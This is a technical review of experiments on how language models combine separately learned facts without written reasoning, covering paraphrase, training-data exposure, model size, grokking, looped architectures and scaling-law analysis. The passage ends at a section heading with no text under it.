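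How the model learned the Scala fact in pretraining must matter. Pretraining text mentions Scala many times, in many wordings, and often in the middle of a longer thought, such as a sentence about the creator of the language in which some program is written. The invented Hay is somebody's spouse in some training examples and has a birthplace in others, but no example combines the two roles. The researchers suspect that the model stores Hay in a form that works as an answer but not as the start of the next look-up, a mismatch like the one that a looped architecture corrected. If pretraining text shows Scala in both roles, combination exposure would be what Hay lacks. But Scala also has far more mentions and wordings than Hay, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

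Moving from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, which was close to OpenAI's best model at the time, did not improve results on the test with two new facts. All four models scored at chance, so the test can't show whether a larger model was any closer to succeeding. The researchers reported the version with one natural fact, which might have shown a trend, only for Llama 3 8B.

### How little a model has to change

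In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that a larger model would do better after fine-tuning because it has more room for the new facts. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the unnamed cities and functions of Treutlein and colleagues. In another task, the model learned to always choose the risky option and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

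Adding these parameters at one layer worked as well on the risk task as adding them at every layer. On the cities and functions, the single-layer version worked where the every-layer version failed, probably because it was less prone to overfitting the training examples. The researchers measured what the single-layer version added to the model's internal state at 40 points in two texts, one from the training data and one an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line each time.

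That suggested a simpler method, so they trained only a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer. On the risk, city and function tasks, this did as well as LoRA or better. Retraining it from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector, so more than one direction works.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as Tokyo, caution and division by four, and can already use those representations to answer questions, so fine-tuning only has to link the new label to the right representation. A steering vector has a few thousand parameters, in a model with 12 billion. If they are right, even a small model has plenty of room for the new information, and a gap between sizes has to come from how well each model represents the concept after pretraining or how well it uses that representation.

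Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed even less of the model. They introduced new symbols and trained only their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the symbols in the model. The training statements had the form "a < b" and "b < c", and the test asked about a and c. Models mostly did better than chance, though not reliably on every question. The analysis suggests that the main reasoning happened during training, when the embeddings took on an orderly arrangement, rather than when the model answered. For such simple relations, a model may not need enough layers to follow a chain at test time.

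This account has limits. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model should behave riskily only when a trigger appears and then report having such a trigger, but neither LoRA nor the vector produced the right reports. They tested only one size of model, and none of their tasks required joining two invented facts. In the chain from Russ to Showing, both the person in the middle and the city were new, so pretraining had left no existing concept for a vector to point to. That would fit the failure on fully invented chains and the partial success with Scala, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

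### Varying the wording and the size together

Berglund and colleagues compared repetition with paraphrase only on the largest GPT-3. Their experiment shows that wording matters for that model and that model size matters with one kind of data, but not whether the effect of wording depends on model size. Later studies come closer to answering that question.

*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) taught a Llama model facts about companies, with between zero and five paraphrases of each. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase and began to level off at about three. The 300 wordings that Berglund and colleagues used were probably far more than a model needs to recall a fact, though acting on a fact may take more wordings than recalling it.

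In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) varied both training data and model size. They wrote 75 invented news items, each with five questions about its consequences, and tested six Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One item defined a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions was to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

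The researchers then had each model write paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers about the news as its own extra training data. Questions and answers worked best, and for the larger models they raised scores on the mathematics and coding items almost to the level reached with the news in the prompt. Paraphrases had little effect in a 14-billion-parameter model whose training they followed closely.

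Larger models gained more from this, but they also wrote their own training data, which might have been better. Park and colleagues therefore trained every model on the data from every other model, 36 combinations in all. Good results needed both a sufficiently capable model and sufficiently good data. Better data did not gradually make up for a smaller model.

However, more training seemed to make up for fewer parameters only above a threshold size. Models with 3 billion parameters or more reached similar accuracy on the mathematics items when trained with the same amount of computation. Smaller models use less computation per token, so they went through the data more often for the same total. The smallest models still did not catch up. This evidence comes from one subject with 15 news items, and the researchers call it preliminary.

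The questions and answers also make the gain harder to interpret. A model that writes its own questions about addiplication will probably work out some examples, which then become training data. Some of the gain may come from having seen conclusions in training, which is closer to combination exposure than to reasoning from the news item alone.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, give the clearest comparison so far of how the wording of training text and model size affect learning. They took 36 documents that appeared after OLMo-2's training data ended, including research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and continued pretraining all four sizes of OLMo-2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 100 training steps mixed text about these documents with ordinary web text. The models saw either the original repeatedly, the original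 with nine paraphrases, or conceptual rewrites as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, with the same number of tokens about the documents in each case. Some test questions were about facts stated in a document, while others required the model to infer something that wasn't stated.

The table gives the accuracy of the 7B model on multiple-choice questions in a run that imitated the original pretraining as closely as possible.

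| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases did no better than repetition here, and neither improved the inferences by as much as a point, while rewrites improved them by about eight or nine points. With the same text at every model size, the gain from rewrites was close to zero at 1B, appeared at 7B, and grew with size up to 32B. Comparing the four sizes on repeated originals alone would not have shown this.

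Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases do help when the model processes little text per parameter update, but help less as the batch grows. This may reconcile their result with that of Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on eight documents at a time.

The test for leaks has a weakness. It checked that the rewrites contain the exact answer phrases less often than the originals do, which rules out simple copying. But a textbook chapter explains why things follow from each other, so it may state an inference in other words. In the example used to illustrate the method, the question asks which quantity a new technique no longer has to estimate, and the textbook version explains that this quantity cancels out. The rewrites may therefore add combination exposure as well as variety, and the larger models may be better at using statements that already join the facts rather than at joining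 facts themselves.

### What fine-tuning cannot equalise

Every experiment in this section gives models of all sizes the same exposure to the new facts, but not to the older knowledge that the questions also require. For example, a model needs to know German to answer as Pangolin, and it needs to know who created Scala to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-3 was already familiar with their tasks from pretraining, and that tasks with no examples in the pretraining data would be a tougher test.

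How much pretraining confounds a comparison of sizes depends on the models. All the GPT-3 sizes had processed the same 300 billion tokens, so a gap between them after fine-tuning comes from size. But that gap includes both what the larger model retained from pretraining and any advantage it has in reasoning from the new facts. The pretraining text differs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so differences in exposure to German or Scala count as differences in size.

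Treutlein and colleagues found a clear case of pretraining overriding fine-tuning data. When the hidden city was Ankara, their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after they added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The distances were enough to identify Ankara, but Istanbul is much more famous. The researchers then used only famous cities. A model with different pretraining text might have identified Ankara from the same distances, and someone comparing the two models could have attributed the result to some other difference between them, such as size.

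Equal exposure to the new facts doesn't guarantee equal learning either. A learning rate or number of passes that suits one model size may undertrain or overtrain another, and the larger GPT-3 models learned the chatbot descriptions from fewer examples. Researchers can partly correct for this by first checking that each model knows the single facts, as in the two-hop experiments. For the natural facts, though, a model that has read about Scala's creator 50 times and one that has read about him 50,000 times may both pass the check. To equalize that exposure, researchers would also have to control the pretraining text.

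## Training from scratch with controlled phrasing and fact combinations

Researchers can control the pretraining text by writing all of it themselves. They invent people or abstract symbols and train a small model only on text about them. They can then change the mentions, wording or combinations of facts one at a time while keeping model size fixed.

### One wording or several

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. The generator chose nearly all of these details at random, so a model can't guess Anya's major from her university.

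The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy depended heavily on which biographies the model had trained on.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
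| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wordings in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wordings in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

Training lasted equally long in every case, so the model was trained on about 540 biographies of each person, whether copies or variations, and entity frequency was the same in every row. After 540 copies of a biography, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly but rarely answer questions about it. Paraphrase count doesn't explain the whole gain either, because showing the same sentences in five different orders was enough to reach 70% accuracy.

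To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a person's details from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only just before the text named it. The model had learned which employer follows a particular sequence of sentences, but had not linked the employer to Anya's name. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered versions, a classifier could identify all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

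A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed on the questions after 1,350 training passes over data with one biography per person. It had enough capacity to store the facts, since Allen-Zhu later estimated that models hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and the details of all 100,000 people come to only about 5 million bits.

Text about other people did help. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text in place of the celebrities had no such effect, so the added text had to resemble the biographies. Varied descriptions of some people can therefore help a model answer questions about others who are described only once. Comparing common and rare entities within one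 model would miss this benefit, because the rare entities already benefit from the varied text about the common ones.

### Using a fact without writing it down

In companion experiments, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested whether a model can use a fact it can recall. They chose models that could state nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of majors. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, which a model could learn only from example questions. The table shows accuracy on questions about 50,000 people after fine-tuning on questions about the other 50,000.

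| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Answer after writing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even-numbered month? | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was the first person born later in the year than the second? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did the first person study a luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much do the luckiness scores differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

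The models learned to answer the questions about months, although they needed thousands of examples to classify 12 months as odd or even. With 100 majors, they did little better than guessing. Adding written steps to half of the fine-tuning examples did not improve their immediate answers.

The researchers repeated the test with a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 5 million people. With training questions about 50,000 people, it got 51.4% of the comparisons of majors right, no better than the small model. With questions about 2.5 million people, it reached 69.7%, but it still scored 1.2% on the difference between scores. The gain on comparisons came from more examples, though the larger model also had to store facts about many more people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of model size.

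They concluded that scaling up might not remove the weakness, and pointed out that GPT-4 had it too. Later models have weakened that conclusion, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra answer questions with three or more hops without written steps. One possible reason for the controlled result is that the tested people had never appeared in a comparison. Chan and colleagues' small models did learn to compare countries, and every country in their training data had appeared in other comparisons.

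### People who never appear in a combined statement

Karmim and colleagues varied this kind of exposure deliberately. They gave each of their 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, which allows two-hop questions such as "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. Everyone appears in biographies, but only people in the first group, the exposed people, also appear in text that joins two facts.

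The researchers tried nine formats for this additional text. Some sentences name the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others omit it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Structured records with labelled fields give the same information more compactly. When a format included combined statements, they made up 70% of each training batch and biographies made up the other 30%.

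After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed ones. The table shows the results for a model with 124 million parameters.

| Combined statements in pretraining | Exposed people, two-hop | Unexposed people, two-hop | Unexposed people, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
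| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Records that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people never rose above 2% in any format. Three-hop accuracy stayed equally low for everyone, including the exposed people.

Sentences that name the bridge did not help on their own. If a sentence mentions Delia Crane, the model can predict Ashford from her name and never has to do so from Marcus alone. Karmim and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn direct associations from these sentences, which match the test poorly because test questions don't name the bridge.

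The additional text crowded out the biographies, and in one format the model's accuracy on single facts about unexposed people fell from 97% to 40%. Poor recall can't explain the model's two-hop failures on these people, however, because the composition rate was also zero for them.

### Recalled conclusions or joined facts

The successes in this experiment are harder to interpret than the failures. The tested questions about exposed people were new to the model, but the pretraining text probably stated most of the answers. Sentences that omit the bridge added about 70 million tokens of distinct text, or about 87 tokens for each of the 800,000 two-hop facts about exposed people, which is enough to state each fact several times. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer the question about his friend's birthplace without combining two facts.

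The composition rates support the same conclusion. In the six formats that include statements without the bridge, the model answered 54% to 76% of two-hop questions about exposed people correctly. Its composition rate was lower in each of these formats, between 44% and 60%. It therefore did better on questions where it had missed at least one of the single facts than on questions where it knew both, which is hard to explain if it was combining the facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the additional text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

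They also argue that their claim "concerns exposure, not capacity", because extra parameters can't make up for a missing training signal. To support this, they trained models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on the biographies without any combined statements. All three scored about 1% on two-hop questions about the unexposed group. These are standard designs with 12 layers in the smallest and 36 in the largest, so tripling the depth did not help either.

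This is good evidence, but only for a narrow range of model sizes. The largest model, with 774 million parameters, is smaller than OLMo-2 1B, while the OLMo-2 models began to compare countries by area only somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, the 774-million model had only 60 million tokens of distinct text to learn, so it had far more parameters per fact than any OLMo-2 model and may count as large for its task.

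A more serious limitation is that the experiment compares sizes only for models that had no combined statements in pretraining. All the results with combined statements come from the smallest size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would learn more from the same combined statements or need fewer of them. The researchers also cite the constant gap across GPT-3 sizes, but the gap has shrunk with size in later model families, such as OLMo-2 and Llama 3.

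### Testing combinations that the text never states

A cleaner test of whether a model can join facts has to withhold the tested conclusions while training the model on other combinations. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using abstract symbols instead of people. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the model on all 40,000 facts. They joined only 95% of these facts into two-hop facts, trained the model on some of the two-hop facts as well, and tested it on the rest.

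An eight-layer model learned the training data almost perfectly in about 14,000 steps but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations by then. The researchers kept training it on the same data, and its accuracy on new combinations approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The speed of the jump depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the data. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no difference. Larger models behaved the same way but needed fewer steps.

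Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by how much a model has to store. If the data contains 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts (a ratio of 7.2, counting only the single facts used in combinations), a model that memorises everything stores about 314,000 facts. A model that joins facts when needed stores at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. The training procedure penalises large parameter values, which gradually favours the method that stores less. At a ratio of 0.5, the data would contain only 19,000 two-hop facts, and joining would save little or nothing.

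The model never learned to combine the 5% of facts that the researchers had set aside, even after 2 million steps. This matches the failure on unexposed people, except that here the model had clearly learned to combine other facts.

The same limit did not apply to comparison, where the two look-ups can run in parallel. Models trained to compare the attributes of two entities could also do so for facts that had never appeared in a comparison. This seems to conflict with the biography models' failure to judge which major was luckier. The difference may be that Wang and colleagues' models had comparisons in their data throughout a very long training run, while the biography models had them only in fine-tuning.

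### Only the second fact needs practice

A fact is practised if the training data also uses it inside a two-hop fact. The set-aside facts are unpractised because they appear only alone. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested questions that mix the two kinds and found three stages of learning. The model first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new combinations of practised facts. Much later, it learned to answer questions that start with an unpractised fact and end with a practised one. It never learned to answer questions that end with an unpractised fact.

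In a more targeted test, the researchers kept certain facts in the training data, including as the first half of two-hop facts, but never used them as the second half. The model failed on questions where one of these facts came second, but its other answers did not suffer. The more often a fact appeared as a second half in the data, the earlier the model could use it that way in new questions. A model trained only on two-hop facts, without the single facts, also learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer.

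Ye and colleagues thus find that the training text has to include Ben's birth year as the end of a chain that runs through Ben, but it doesn't have to use Ann's friendship with Ben in any chain.

Karmim and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these two requirements. Unexposed people have only unexposed friends and enemies, so the second fact in every question about them is unpractised. The model might well have correctly answered a question about an unexposed person with an exposed friend. This reading fits the fine-tuning results, in which Llama 3 8B could sometimes join a new fact to an old one about Scala but could not join two new facts. The pretraining text could easily have included other chains that ended with Scala's creator.

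### Where the model stores the second fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation based on the order of a model's layers. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on data like that of Wang and colleagues. The question of when Ann's closest friend was born can illustrate the explanation.

1. The lower layers process "Ann's closest friend" and, by about layer 5, produce an internal representation of Ben.
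2. The upper layers have to combine that representation with "born" to get 1984.
3. When the model trains on the single fact that Ben was born in 1984, the lower layers do the whole look-up. By layer 5, the year is already there, and the upper layers only convert it into the output.
4. The upper layers therefore never learn Ben's birth year unless the training data also uses it as the end of a chain.

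Wang and colleagues had reached much the same explanation, that a model able to combine facts stores in its upper layers a second copy of every fact it has practised as a second hop.

Two results support the account. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the model's final internal state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing little. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. When the researchers prevented layers 6 to 8 from using information from the earlier part of the input, accuracy barely changed on single facts but fell almost to zero on two-hop questions.

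Finding the bridge entity is not enough for a model to answer new two-hop questions. Ye and colleagues could identify the entity from the model's internal state in 92% of cases while the model was still memorising and could answer few such questions. The model succeeded on new combinations when it represented a bridge entity such as Ben the same way whichever person led to him. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by replacing the representation of Ben in one question with one taken from another context. As training went on, the answer stayed correct after more of these swaps.

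### Using the same layers twice

If the account is correct, giving the upper layers access to the single facts should fix the failure without any new two-hop facts. The researchers first gave this access directly, by training the upper layers on unpractised single facts presented as internal representations. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed. They then built a looped model, in which the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four.

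| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | about 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | about 0% | 84% |

The looped model has half as many distinct layers as the standard one and was trained on no additional fact combinations, so neither more parameters nor more data exposure can explain its advantage. It also worked on sentences about real entities from Wikidata, though less well. When neither fact had been practised, accuracy was 66% with one architecture and 62% with another.

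Depth still mattered once the layers were shared. A looped model with four layers scored only about 10% on questions with two unpractised facts, and models with 8, 16 and 24 layers did progressively better and learned faster. In this setting, size determines how well a model joins facts only after the architecture has made joining possible, which is a more limited role than rising scores across models would suggest.

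The change in architecture may not be necessary. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained standard models on single facts and no two-hop facts, adding only trivial examples in which the model copied each bridge entity, such as "Ben" to "Ben". In the simplest version of the task, the models then answered two-hop questions almost perfectly. Without the copying examples, nothing in training teaches a model that Ben as an answer and Ben as the subject of a question are the same entity.

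This weakens the claim that pretraining must include combined statements. But the models learned a direct link from the first entity to the answer, which even a one-layer model could learn. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining already teaches something similar, because models learn to copy and restate text.

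### Whether natural text supplies the practice

Training longer on the same text can't replace this practice. The 682-million-parameter model failed after 1,350 passes over single biographies, and Karmim and colleagues' models failed on unexposed people after processing 39 billion tokens. Extra passes did produce the delayed jump in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but only for facts that the data already used as second halves.

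New natural text differs because it can contain new combinations of facts. For example, the invented sentence "The president's widow was born in Ohio" puts a birthplace at the end of a chain without naming the widow. But writers often name her, as in "The president's widow, Jane Smith, was born in Ohio", and statements of that kind did not improve two-hop accuracy in the biography experiments. Counting every statement that joins two facts would therefore overstate how much useful exposure a model gets.

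The ratio of two-hop to single facts may also be too low in natural sources. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a threshold for delayed generalisation of about 5.4 two-hop facts per single fact. A widely used set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia has about 0.5. When other researchers raised the ratio to 6.25 by adding facts, a model learned to answer new combinations of practised facts but still failed on combinations of unpractised facts.

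Facts about some parts of the world are much more densely connected. From the facts surrounding 100 well-connected people in Wikidata, the researchers could build 9.6 two-hop facts per single fact, after removing chains that might allow shortcuts. Like the figure for the Wikipedia questions, this is a count of possible combinations, and writers may state only a few of them.

If practice is concentrated on well-connected entities, that would fit Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models join facts well through countries because text often combines facts about countries. It could also explain how OLMo 7B answered a few two-hop questions whose first and last entities had never appeared together in its training text, because the second fact in each question could have ended other chains that began with different people.

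Larger training runs on varied text should then raise composition rates partly because more facts appear as a second hop at least once. Researchers could test this by counting how often each fact appears as a second hop in an open corpus. Searching for names would miss the most useful cases, though, because those sentences leave out the bridge entity's name.

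## How size and rarity interact when tasks are planted in training text

Most of the experiments with invented people varied the training data but not the model size. Measuring how size and exposure interact requires varying both, preferably in ordinary web text, where an invented fact competes with everything else the model is learning. In a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Huang and colleagues planted small invented tasks in real pretraining text at rates they chose, then trained models of five sizes on it.

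### Gaps that more text can close, and gaps that it can't

Huang and colleagues define two ways a small model can fall behind a large one. Both definitions compare loss, the prediction error that training minimises. Both also assume the large model's training was compute-optimal, meaning its developer divided a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text in the way that gives the lowest loss.

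- A gap is *learnable via data scaling* if the small model has the higher loss when its own training is compute-optimal, but would have the lower loss after unlimited text. Such a model is merely undertrained.
- A gap is *learnable via model scaling* if the small model's loss would stay higher, by more than a small margin, however much text it processed.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs lets us work out where one kind of gap ends and the other begins:

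L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula predicts a loss of L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited text. Unlimited text removes only the last term, so a model's excess loss, meaning its loss above L₀, can never fall below A/N^α.

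The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer on a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger has to cut its text by about 1%. The size penalty then falls by α percent and the text penalty rises by β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The text penalty is therefore α/β times the size penalty, and the excess loss of a compute-optimal model is

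(1 + α/β) × A/N^α

A small model with unlimited text matches the large one when its own size penalty equals this amount. That happens at

N(small) = N(large) × (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the fraction about a tenth. With unlimited text, a model would need about 10 billion parameters to match a compute-optimal model of 100 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was inaccurate, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and estimated α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658, which raises the fraction to about a seventh.

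Their version of the formula gives these figures for a compute-optimal model of 10 billion parameters and two smaller ones:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 203 billion | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.313 |
| 2 billion | 14 trillion | 0.281 | 0.032 | 0.313 |
| 1 billion | unlimited | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |

The 2-billion-parameter model needs about 70 times as many tokens and 14 times as much computation to catch up, and the 1-billion-parameter model never does.

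Recent open models have trained on about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal rule recommends, which makes them harder for smaller models to match. If the large model in the example had been trained at that ratio, its text penalty would shrink to about a third of its size, and a small model would need at least 45% of the large model's parameters to match it. The definitions therefore understate how much of the gap between today's released models depends on size.

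### A mistaken argument for the right conclusion

Huang and colleagues argue for gaps of the second kind in a different way, but they use the wrong exponents for loss. They give α as 0.46 and β as 0.51, citing Hoffmann and colleagues. In that paper, those numbers describe how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with the computing budget. The exponents for loss are 0.34 and 0.28.

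They then say that loss falls with model size as N^−0.34 for compute-optimal models and faster, as N^−0.46, with unlimited text. The formula doesn't produce this difference. In the derivation above, both losses fall as N^−α and differ only in the factor in front.

The error affects predictions for larger models. With the paper's exponents, the smallest model that can catch up would grow only 5.5-fold when the large model grows tenfold, so more text would close a growing share of the gaps. With the exponents that follow from the formula, it would also grow tenfold, and that share would stay the same. The paper's main conclusion still holds, because A/N^α is larger for a smaller model whatever the exponents are.

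The formula is less reliable at the extremes, including when text is unlimited. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that it fits poorly when size or text is very large or very small, because it treats the two penalties as separate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes linking them by raising their sum to a further power. The cut-off is still (1 + α/β)^(−1/α), because equal sums have equal powers, but the exponents have to be estimated again. Those estimates still depend on training runs with varied ratios of tokens to parameters, and Kricheli and colleagues show that a formula with an interaction between size and text needs even more varied runs.

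None of this is specific to out-of-context reasoning, because loss is an average over all the text a model predicts. A small part of that loss could come from two-hop questions or from the spelling of rare chemical names. The formula implies that a small model will miss something a large one learns, but it doesn't identify what that is.

### Why small models lose what rare examples teach

To find out what small models miss, Huang and colleagues built a simplified system that they could analyse exactly. It has 32 prediction tasks. The answer to each task depends on certain features of the input, some of which matter more than others, and no two tasks share a feature. All the tasks pass through one shared layer of width N, so the model can keep at most N features. Every model could learn any single task on its own, so a failure had to come from competition between tasks.

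They proved that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is

utility = how often the task appears × how strongly the feature affects the answer

Suppose three tasks make up 60%, 35% and 5% of the examples, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The strongest features of the two common tasks have utilities of 0.60 and 0.35. Their second features follow at 0.15 and 0.09, and the third feature of the most common task is next at 0.07. The strongest feature of the rare task ranks sixth, at 0.05. A model of width 5 would therefore use all its capacity on the two common tasks and learn nothing about the rare one.

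Trained models behaved this way. When every task had a single feature, a model of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks, and ten times as much training did not help it learn the others. But when some tasks were more complex, with answers spread over more features, a model could learn a rarer task before a more common but more complex one.

The ranking describes where training ends up. It doesn't explain what happens when a small model does see a rare example, which changes the model's parameters like any other example. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that two tasks share. Let θ measure how far the neuron leans towards the rare task. If G updates on the common task follow a rare example, then

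θ after G updates ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where θ₀ is the lean just after the rare example and η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.01, about half of the lean is left after 35 common updates, 14% after 100, and practically nothing after 1,000. The next rare example has to start again from zero.

A wider model avoids this because the common tasks change the shared layer only through the part of their signal that the model hasn't yet captured. Once a wide model predicts the common tasks well, their updates become weak and leave the spare width alone. A rare feature then survives if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature the model stores, and each increase in width lowers that threshold.

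To test whether forgetting was the cause, the researchers changed when the models saw examples of the rare task but not how many they saw. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put all the missed examples into one batch. Narrow models learned something from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide models kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what every model had learned by the end, but the decline was much steeper in narrow models.

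### Planting tasks in real pretraining text

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with language models, using OLMo's architecture and the first 210 billion tokens of OLMo 7B's training text in the original order. Because models of every size trained on the same text, the smallest had far more text per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
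| 4M | 7 million | 8 | 64 | about 30,000 |
| 20M | 29 million | 16 | 192 | about 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 | about 570 |
| 1B | 1.3 billion | 16 | 2,048 | about 160 |
| 4B | 4.7 billion | 16 | 4,096 | about 45 |

The planted tasks use 100 words picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. Each example in the comparison task has two of these words, then a third that indicates whether the first has the lower number. "Address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze", because "pony" stands for true. In the addition task, the third word is the one whose number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The words' numbers never appear in the examples. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers put half of them in the training text and tested the models on the other half.

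They planted the examples at rates between 7.8×10⁻³ and 2.4×10⁻⁸ per token. The lowest rate is one example per 42 million tokens, or about 5,000 over the whole run. To check that these rates were realistic, they estimated how often two similar tasks, such as adding two numbers below 100, appeared in the ordinary text, and tracked how quickly the models learned them.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies in the training text than smaller models needed, on unseen pairs as well as training pairs. Every model learned the comparison task sooner when it appeared more often. On the addition task, only the larger models showed grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples, and only at the higher frequencies.

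Huang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at equal loss on ordinary web text. At rates from 2.4×10⁻⁶ to 2.4×10⁻⁵, all sizes had about the same loss on the planted task, so the larger models only reached that loss sooner. At 2.4×10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, larger models had a lower task loss, and the smaller models' task loss levelled off one after another. It levelled off in the same way when the sizes were compared at equal computation.

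This is relevant to the correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps across released models. Perplexity is calculated from the general loss, so two models with equal perplexity can differ in whether they have learned something rare. It is less clear that the small models would never have caught up with more training. They had already processed hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and ten times as much training did not help in the simplified system. But the researchers did not test this in the language models.

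The timing of the planted examples also mattered here. The researchers planted N examples every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the overall rate stayed the same. The models learned less when the gaps were long, but short gaps made almost no difference.

To look for overwriting directly, the researchers measured whether updates from ordinary text pushed the neurons most involved in the comparison task along the direction that matters for it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1B model, the similarity was close to zero, with a spread of 0.02 from batch to batch. In the 20M model, it averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so unrelated text kept changing the neurons used for the task. This is good evidence of interference, though it covers one task and a selection of neurons in the first layer.

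### Overwriting outside the planted tasks

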